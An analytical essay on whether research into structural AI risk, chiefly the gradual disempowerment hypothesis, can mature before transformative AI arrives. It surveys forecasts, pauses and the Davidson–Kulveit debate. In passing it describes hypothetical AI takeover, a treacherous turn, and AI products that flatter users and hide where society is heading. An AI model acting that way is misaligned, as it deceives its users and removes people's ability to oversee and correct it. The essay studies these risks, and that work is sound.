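# Whether short AI timelines leave room for slow maturation of structural risk research

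## What is structural AI risk research, and what does it still lack?

Structural AI risk research studies harms that come from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives, competition and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. It draws on political science, economics, history and game theory as well as machine learning, and it overlaps with AI governance, the wider field that asks how states, companies and international bodies should steer the technology. Its best-known hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence. The field is young, and its researchers still disagree about its basic concepts. Some forecasters expect AI powerful enough to transform society within a few years, so it is unclear whether the research has time to mature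 at an ordinary academic pace.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, usually with malice, for instance to fake a politician's voice. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses a great deal because it covers only the last step in a chain of causes, where a person misuses the system or the system fails.

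An everyday example of structural risk is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would still have faced pressure to trade safety for a smooth ride.

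The same reasoning gives a rough test for other cases. If the harm would probably not have happened had the person or machine at the end of the chain behaved differently, "accident" or "misuse" describes it well enough. If somebody else under the same pressure would have done much the same thing, the more important cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

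In the Uber case, existing incentives made an AI system more dangerous. AI can also change incentives, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give nuclear deterrence as an example. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines and missile launchers easy to track, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the odds of war, even if the war itself involved no AI system.

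People have used the term in different senses ever since. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, one can ask how far incentives contribute to a particular risk, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" should get. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reads the word more narrowly, as suggesting that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash, the field's standard example, fits the broader reading but arguably not Shah's, since the engineers knew what they were switching off.

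*Clarifications* allows a workable compromise in which a risk counts as structural when structural causes are especially important to it, though this leaves the category with vague edges. That definition is good enough for discussion but less useful to anyone who has to divide a budget.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper offers a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could arise from present conditions. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, breaks the argument into a chain of six claims in its profile, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*.

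Economies and governments now serve human interests tolerably well. They also produce wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Elections help, but Kulveit and his co-authors think much of this alignment exists because institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and officials, and a culture that left its members unable to work would have trouble lasting.

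Now suppose AI does most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep their human staff would lose ground to firms that replace them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little financial reason to care whether its citizens are content. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagined citizens whose only income is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They would get ahead by persuading the government to give their own group more, and many would end up as something like full-time activists.

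The last part of the argument is that a loss in one domain weakens the tools for reversing losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect wages through law. Media companies can use AI to make content that changes what people want, which makes it harder to defend human work through custom. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that the process could become permanent and, in the extreme case, end in human extinction.

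The scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone or seize anything. Early adopters of AI do well, so others copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Clear signs that institutions have drifted away from human interests may appear only after this point.

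Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that an AI system aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for that party. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answered in forum comments that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. In his example, neighbouring states in an arms race each have their own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or refuse a power-sharing deal for fear of where it would lead.

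Duvenaud says he is not certain, and he thinks the answer depends on the empirical question of whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He allows that things might be fine if coordination is easy. Nobody has an established way to measure how hard coordination would be in societies full of advanced AI, so the central disagreement about the hypothesis remains unresolved.

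### A field without a paradigm

Structural risk research seems to be preparadigmatic, a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for the achievements and assumptions that a scientific community shares. Researchers who have a paradigm know which questions matter, which data bear on them and roughly what a solution would look like, so they can solve puzzles without first settling the foundations. Kuhn called this work normal science, and it occupies most scientists for most of their careers. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field do not yet share a problem statement, methods or standards of success, so they spend much of their effort arguing about where to begin.

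AI researchers already call some neighbouring fields "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanatory note, reports that people often apply the term to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and especially to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. *Components of strategic clarity* calls long-term AI governance "at least partially pre-paradigmatic", and the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* finds that the field's research programmes are unclear to both insiders and outsiders. Nobody prominent appears to have made the term a standard label for structural risk, so it is safest to treat it as borrowed and to check whether it fits.

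Structural risk research has less agreement about what it should explain than agent foundations, which *Pre-paradigmatic* notes at least has a generally agreed cluster of phenomena and problems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power, and that the idea is more a useful way to think about those dangers than an important risk of its own. Duvenaud himself has said that gradual disempowerment is perhaps a subset or an extension of the alignment problem. A newcomer could reasonably be unsure whether there is a separate subject to study.

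Methods vary just as widely. In July 2025 Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks. Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Dafoe, used historical episodes to argue that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with evolutionary game theory, which models mathematically how strategies spread. He argued that under certain conditions, such as competition between only two states, there can be stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare.

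MacInnes and Patell could easily both be right, since MacInnes describes what competition sometimes does and Patell describes what it need not do in a restricted model. The field lacks a shared view of how much a historical parallel should count against a model, or of how closely a world of many states and companies resembles a contest between two. Other speakers presented experiments on feedback between AI-generated and human writing, or comparisons with corporate law. This breadth is welcome at this stage, but it makes the results hard to combine.

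The field's standards of success are its weakest part. After the workshop, Duvenaud said nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected once AGI exists. He wished the speakers had offered more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is in general". *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025) still listed as open questions what the goal is, how gradual disempowerment interacts with other AI risks, and which indicators to measure to see whether a threat is developing.

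80,000 Hours gives a similar picture in its profile for people choosing a career. The profile is marked "Exploratory", which describes its depth and is not a rating of the field. The organisation feels very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, finds it unclear which interventions would be best, and guesses that the best way to help is to do more research to understand the problem. It expects policy work to become important later, if understanding of the threat models and possible solutions improves. This advice puts conceptual research before policy and assumes there will be time for both.

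Duvenaud thought that work on the "treacherous turn", the scenario in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, was still short of money. But he called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning less ready to use new funds as soon as they arrive. His remark deserves some weight because he co-wrote the field's founding paper and wants more people to join, which might lead him to exaggerate the field's importance but not the difficulty of putting new people and money to use.

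What is missing, then, is mostly conceptual groundwork: work that defines the problem, its mechanisms, its measures and what success would be.

### A slow field and a fast technology

This kind of groundwork tends to be slow. Some steps depend on earlier ones, so adding people does not shorten it proportionally. It is hard, for example, to choose an indicator of lost human influence before defining influence, and hard to test a remedy before choosing the indicator. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that structural questions would take time and effort, and gave that as a reason to start early. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared almost six years later. Few people were working on the subject in between, so the gap is poor evidence of how fast a well-staffed field could move, but it gives no reason to expect a settled theory soon.

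Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, may arrive before structural risk research matures. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which an AI milestone, such as this one, is reached. Someone with a "short timeline" puts much of the probability on the next few years but may still allow a fair chance that it takes decades. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* concludes that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is coming soon.

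Hurrying structural risk research is also risky. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that collective norms for AI would require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and political means of punishing violations. Structural risk research still lacks that common definition. If governments act on the wrong one, they may solve the wrong problem. Douglas, for example, worries that readers who reduce gradual disempowerment to competitive pressure will think that dealing with competition is a full solution. But if researchers take the time they need to get the definition right, it may come too late to use.

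Whether structural risk research matures in time depends on when takeoff and lock-in happen, as well as on AI timelines. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do most AI research and AI far beyond human ability. It may be short or long regardless of how soon it begins. Lock-in is the point after which an arrangement of power or values is very hard to reverse. It could come during takeoff or well after it. In principle, it could also come before takeoff if people hand over enough control to weaker systems.

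The speed of change also affects how likely gradual disempowerment is. Duvenaud concedes that an argument for faster change would be a good objection to the plausibility of the scenario, which needs a sustained period of technological unemployment in which institutions can drift. If a single AI system or a small group took control within months, gradual disempowerment would hardly have begun. But the drift need not take generations. Kulveit and his co-authors contrast it with a relatively sudden loss of control, in a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes with approval in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. A process can be slower than a sudden takeover and still finish within years. The hardest case for the field is therefore a short timeline with a fairly slow takeoff, in which transformative AI arrives before the concepts are ready and institutions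 still have several years to drift.

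## How much time is there, and which deadline matters?

How much time structural risk research has depends on which event would make its results useless. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six dates that people may mean by "AI timelines", from the development of a particular AI system to the death of everyone on Earth. Four dates matter most for this field: the automation of AI research, superintelligence, the loss of people's bargaining power, and lock-in.

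AI research is automated once a company can develop better AI without human researchers. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual work. People lose their bargaining power when institutions no longer need them, because strikes, protests and withheld taxes then put little pressure on those in charge.

The deadlines that matter most for structural risk research are the loss of citizens' bargaining power and lock-in, because somebody has to act on the findings. If a researcher works out which taxes or voting rules would keep a state dependent on its citizens, citizens who still have bargaining power can push for those rules against the companies and officials who would lose by them. Once citizens lose that power, they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever holds it, and after lock-in even goodwill may not be enough. The automation of AI research would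 not directly affect citizens' ability to act. A company could dismiss its whole research staff while hospitals, ministries and armies still ran on human labour, and a good theory of gradual disempowerment would remain about as useful as before.

People might keep their bargaining power for years after AI research is automated, for instance if regulators, unions or habit keep human staff in place. They might also lose it earlier, since replacing clerks or junior officials probably requires less capable AI than inventing a better AI does. In early 2025, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* allowed that the point of no return might already have passed with the release of r1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Lock-in could also come early if a government used fairly ordinary AI to make itself impossible to remove.

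Lock-in can also come long before the worst of the harm. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought robots would be hard to build and therefore put human extinction 10 to 20 years away. But Davidad expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people. In his view, people would not stay in charge just because they were needed for physical work.

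*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a similar conclusion from deliberately optimistic assumptions. Early superintelligent systems are fairly nice, defences hold and no single power dominates, but ordinary humans die out 10 to 80 years later because the AI systems that grab the most resources leave the most descendants. Humans survive only if a very robust safeguard is in place while systems that care about anything people value are still dominant. Even a year's delay might be too long, since fast digital minds could go through many generations in that time. The essay's author finds both the assumptions and the 80-year figure unrealistic, so its dates aren't worth much as forecasts. But the argument does show why the time available to prepare can be much shorter than the time before the harm occurs.

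### What the forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the most detailed short-timeline forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

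Their November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In July 2026, the median predictions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, were 2028 and 2032 for two definitions of general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and people with strong records of predicting world events. The median answer among the AI experts was 2050.

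Hardly anyone publishes forecasts for lock-in, and even fewer people publish them for the loss of bargaining power. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Davidad gives a looser range without a probability. After the November revision, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something like gradual disempowerment.

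| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
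| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median of August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median of October 2032 | None stated |
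| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | Point of no return | About 50% by 2030 | None stated |
| Davidad, early 2025 | Irrecoverable loss of control | 1–5 years | None stated |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is real disagreement, but part of it comes from differing definitions. An AI system could write all of a company's software and still lack "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher could exist while AI remained worse than a good lawyer at law. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single one would delay the date.

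Both headline dates also depend on conditions, and both are earlier than the dates these forecasters would give without them. The institute's panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 figure applies only if that happens. An expert who held both median views would see a 40% chance (half of 80%) of that happening before 2050, so her unconditional fifty-fifty date would be later, though no actual panellist need hold both views. The 2027 forecast leaves out worlds where companies or governments deliberately slow down.

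### How far to trust the shortest forecasts

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

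Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Progress only doubled, so either they overestimate how much the model helps or something besides their labour, such as computing power, also limits progress. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it probably deserves less weight than the benchmark trend.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that both they and Anthropic's staff remain quite uncertain how to interpret it. Lifland and his colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such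 a large speed-up by November, which may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. If one partly secret report can move a forecast by a year or more, later evidence could move it back.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI progress is slower than projected. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research work are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. His critique uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic is further along than its rivals, and one company would be enough to build a superhuman AI researcher.

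Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been more accurate, at least over short periods. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to plan around 2050 alone, but it is much weaker evidence about lock-in, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

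Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. That seems about right, given how much depends on redacted evidence.

### When institutions stop needing people

We can't infer much about bargaining power from the date when AI research is automated unless we also know how quickly the rest of society adopts AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did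 well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the most careful, set the pace. Individuals can adopt a chatbot without waiting for a committee. Few hospitals may buy an official AI system, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another survey found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

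These surveys are good evidence that AI can spread despite institutional caution, but they don't show that institutions need people less. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still has a job, and the hospital still can't operate without her. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That figure is old, but hours of work replaced are a better indicator of bargaining power than the number of people who have tried a product.

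Economy-wide averages could still be misleading. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A state that no longer needed many soldiers or officials would have less to fear from its citizens, even if most shops and hospitals still employed people. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the founding paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives too little weight to people's physical ability to rebel. If he is right, people could lose much of their bargaining power well before mass unemployment appears in the statistics.

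### If takeoff is fast

A fast takeoff might make gradual disempowerment moot, because a misaligned system, or a company or state with an obedient one, could seize control before institutions drifted. Kulveit has conceded that his hypothesis matters most if a rapid loss of control does not happen first. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone sure of that would have little reason to start a long study of wages and voting.

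But gradual disempowerment could be quick. Mowshowitz compares it to a "slow" takeoff, which can take just a handful of years. He reports Todd's guess that the process might take 5 to 10 years, but thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

Mowshowitz also argues that the problem would remain even if a fast takeoff went well. In what he calls Phase 1, people have to make AI do what its developers and users want, and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of a world where AI is better than they are at nearly everything and competition still pushes companies and governments to stop waiting for human approval. By December 2026 more people were discussing this openly. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes many who oppose a "handover" of the future to AI but realise that strong forces would push towards one even if superintelligence were aligned.

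This reply depends on several rival powers surviving the takeoff. If one actor gains an unbeatable lead, no competitor could force it to hand over more control, and the main danger is what that actor chooses to do. Lock-in would then follow so soon after AI research is automated that the two dates would be nearly the same deadline. Structural research would still matter, but mostly for understanding the race beforehand. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. The fast-takeoff objection is therefore a good reason to study competition between AI companies and states sooner, and a weaker reason to drop the field.

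### Can the deadline move?

In that essay, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He had in mind an extra year or two, and wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

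The actual pauses of 2026 were much shorter. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, though it may have done much of the training before the pause. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

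These delays also came while development was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei made his September appeal during METR's review, which found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as a year before. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei's concern may well be sincere, but a company in that position has strong reasons to keep any voluntary pause short.

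Law could do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. The three recent internal models in METR's study finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each model helped build the next, the next couldn't finish until the wait was over, and nothing else changed, that gap would grow from about six weeks to at least nine to thirteen. The true effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

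Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Only measures on that scale would clearly add years, and none was in force by the start of December 2026.

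Even a long pause in training might do less for structural risk research than for technical safety work. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and customers could keep finding ways to replace staff with them. Mowshowitz expects limits on using AI to be far harder to coordinate than limits on developing it, since every firm and country that holds back loses something immediately. A pause would delay superintelligence and any lock-in that depends on it, but how much it would delay the loss of bargaining power depends on how many people existing models can replace.

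## How much more precise has the research become since 2025?

Extra time would help structural risk research only if researchers used it to make their claims more precise. Four tests give a rough measure of precision: whether researchers agree on a mechanism (the steps by which the harm comes about), whether the mechanism yields a prediction that could fail, whether there is a measurable quantity, and whether there is a remedy whose success people can check.

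Research on the ozone layer eventually passed all four tests. In 1974 chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators, might be destroying ozone in the stratosphere. If they were right, the ozone layer would thin, instruments could detect the thinning, and after a ban the same instruments could show whether the layer recovered. Chin (2025) recounts the case in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and dates the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to 1987. Even with a clear chemical mechanism, getting from hypothesis to treaty took 13 years. The founding paper on gradual disempowerment is less than two years old, and societies are harder to measure than gases. The field is unlikely to have passed every test by now, but it should be getting closer.

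### An agenda, then a list of questions

In 2024, the year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, when there was still little to test, Kyle Kilian proposed an agenda for studying structural risk through mapping, simulation and gaming. Mapping means charting how causes connect, and gaming means having people act out a scenario in assigned roles. All three are ways of looking for a mechanism. Players might hand their decisions to an AI adviser in a way the game's designers hadn't foreseen, but that wouldn't show that real ministers would do the same.

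In May 2025 Raymond Douglas published a list of research projects that was more specific about what was missing. He wanted someone to describe futures that are coherent, feasible and good, and to say what the world should look like in two or three years if things are going well. He called this goal the most helpful thing to work back from, and was spending most of his own time on it.

Douglas's question about how gradual disempowerment interacts with other risks is harder than it may seem. The founding paper holds other AI problems fixed and follows one process to its end, but in reality they would all unfold together. Douglas guesses that moving AI development into a single nationalised laboratory would probably ease the race between companies and so lower the risk of misalignment. It might also make a coup more likely and leave citizens weaker against the state. Someone who studied only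 one of these risks could easily recommend a policy that makes another worse.

On measurement, Douglas asked for a portfolio of indicators, including some way to account for important things that are hard to measure. He said this was the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was making no effort to do it. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his questions in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. According to a later edit, he had received seven. People may have started work without writing to him, but few researchers seem to be waiting for direction.

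An exchange under Douglas's list shows why agreeing on a mechanism matters for the rest of the research. Douglas had suggested building AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Ryan Greenblatt didn't see how that would help, since full automation would presumably follow soon anyway. Douglas answered that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable, so extending it would be worth a lot. Greenblatt replied that the forces in the founding paper seemed to apply almost as much during that period. He added that he couldn't hold in his head a model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper's claims.

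Greenblatt had thought about the subject enough to write his own post on remedies, so if he couldn't reconstruct the mechanism, the paper probably hadn't stated it clearly enough. Douglas partly conceded this elsewhere in his list, writing that he and his co-authors hadn't done a perfect job of explaining what the problem involves beyond competition.

### Does the mechanism need misaligned AI?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group stage a coup, wrote the most probing criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asked who would end up with power in the economy, culture and the state.

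Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but by default humans would still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more computing power and run more copies. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more, a state could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson agrees that a small number of people might end up with most of the wealth, but he doesn't think people as a whole would lose control of the economy.

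Davidson's arguments about culture and the state build on this one. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Ordinary citizens may lose their influence over the state once it no longer needs their work, but the officials and executives at the top would still hold power. He can't see why the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power too, especially if truthful AI advisers were telling them where the competition was leading.

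Without misalignment, then, Davidson expects the mechanism to produce extreme concentration of power. In notes he called very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. On the separate question of when to do the work, he thinks a gradual process leaves time to respond later.

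Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but serve people's interests badly. In this scenario, users prefer products that flatter them. Companies gradually stop offering AI that tells the truth about where society is heading, because the truth makes them look bad, and people adopt beliefs that justify giving away more control. Stopping this would require hundreds of officials and executives to agree. To verify a rival's promises, a country's AI would need to inspect the rival's training data and code, but the rival would fear that the AI might pass on its secrets.

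He found this version more convincing than he had expected and called it a coherent threat model, but he still thought change on that scale unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often happens when an older generation dies off, and he didn't expect that here. A defender of the paper replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, when they leave work and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everybody.

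Kulveit's answer to Davidson was mainly about the word "aligned". If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible, Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen, even without power becoming concentrated among a few people. If "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that solving alignment would also solve gradual disempowerment. Davidson replied that the clarification was useful, but that he disagreed even about the first, weaker meaning.

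They also disagree about how much control the people at the top really have. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, which may differ from serving the person who nominally runs it. He compares this to the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the King's name but the King has almost no say in how the state uses the money. Another commenter objected that the monarchy didn't lose its power unnoticed, since Charles I was beheaded and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals.

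The argument about property went further. Kulveit thinks people who live on investments or tax transfers would depend more heavily on the state, which enforces property rights. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state completely. Someone defending Kulveit's view compared workers with pensioners. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, and it explains how the same law could matter much more to people once they have no wages. But the comparison is about most people, and Davidson had already granted that most people could lose their power.

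Another of the paper's authors objected that Davidson's standard was too high, since a risk needn't be as likely as a coup to be worth studying. Davidson agreed and edited his post. The same author was more worried that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Companies under pressure would then avoid the safe kind even if they knew how to build it. This mechanism is plausible, but relying on it means conceding a good deal to Davidson, because the AI in use would be misaligned.

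Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about the last few hundred powerful people. Nobody in the exchange gave a convincing account of how leaders with loyal and truthful AI would lose control without noticing. His distinction matters less for everyone else, because they lose their bargaining power whether it passes to a few rulers or to no one. It still matters for remedies, because citizens need checks on their leaders if power is concentrating, but the leaders have reason to help if everyone is losing it.

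Others in the debate don't draw that distinction. One commenter under the founding paper put the chance of "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" at about 40%. Davidson would say this figure combines outcomes that differ greatly in likelihood.

### Drawing the path

Also in 2025, Chin tried to put the mechanism into a form that risk managers could use, a risk pathway model, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose their autonomy. In between, AI spreads because it is useful, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin concludes that most of the protection has to come late in the pathway, because people want capable AI.

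Writing the steps down makes them easier to criticize. Davidson would object to the step from losing work to being unable to afford necessities, on the grounds that people could live on investments or taxes. A useful next version would state the conditions of ownership and taxation that step requires.

The model also combines two different ideas. Chin defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The chart instead follows the founding paper's account of an economy that stops needing people, which requires no such event. Chin's historical precedent, the Flash Crash of May 2010, fits the definition better than it fits the chart. One large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it helped erase almost $1 trillion from American share values in under half an hour. The crash was sudden, though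 traders had taken years to automate their work. Prices also soon rebounded, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to be dangerous because there is no such recovery.

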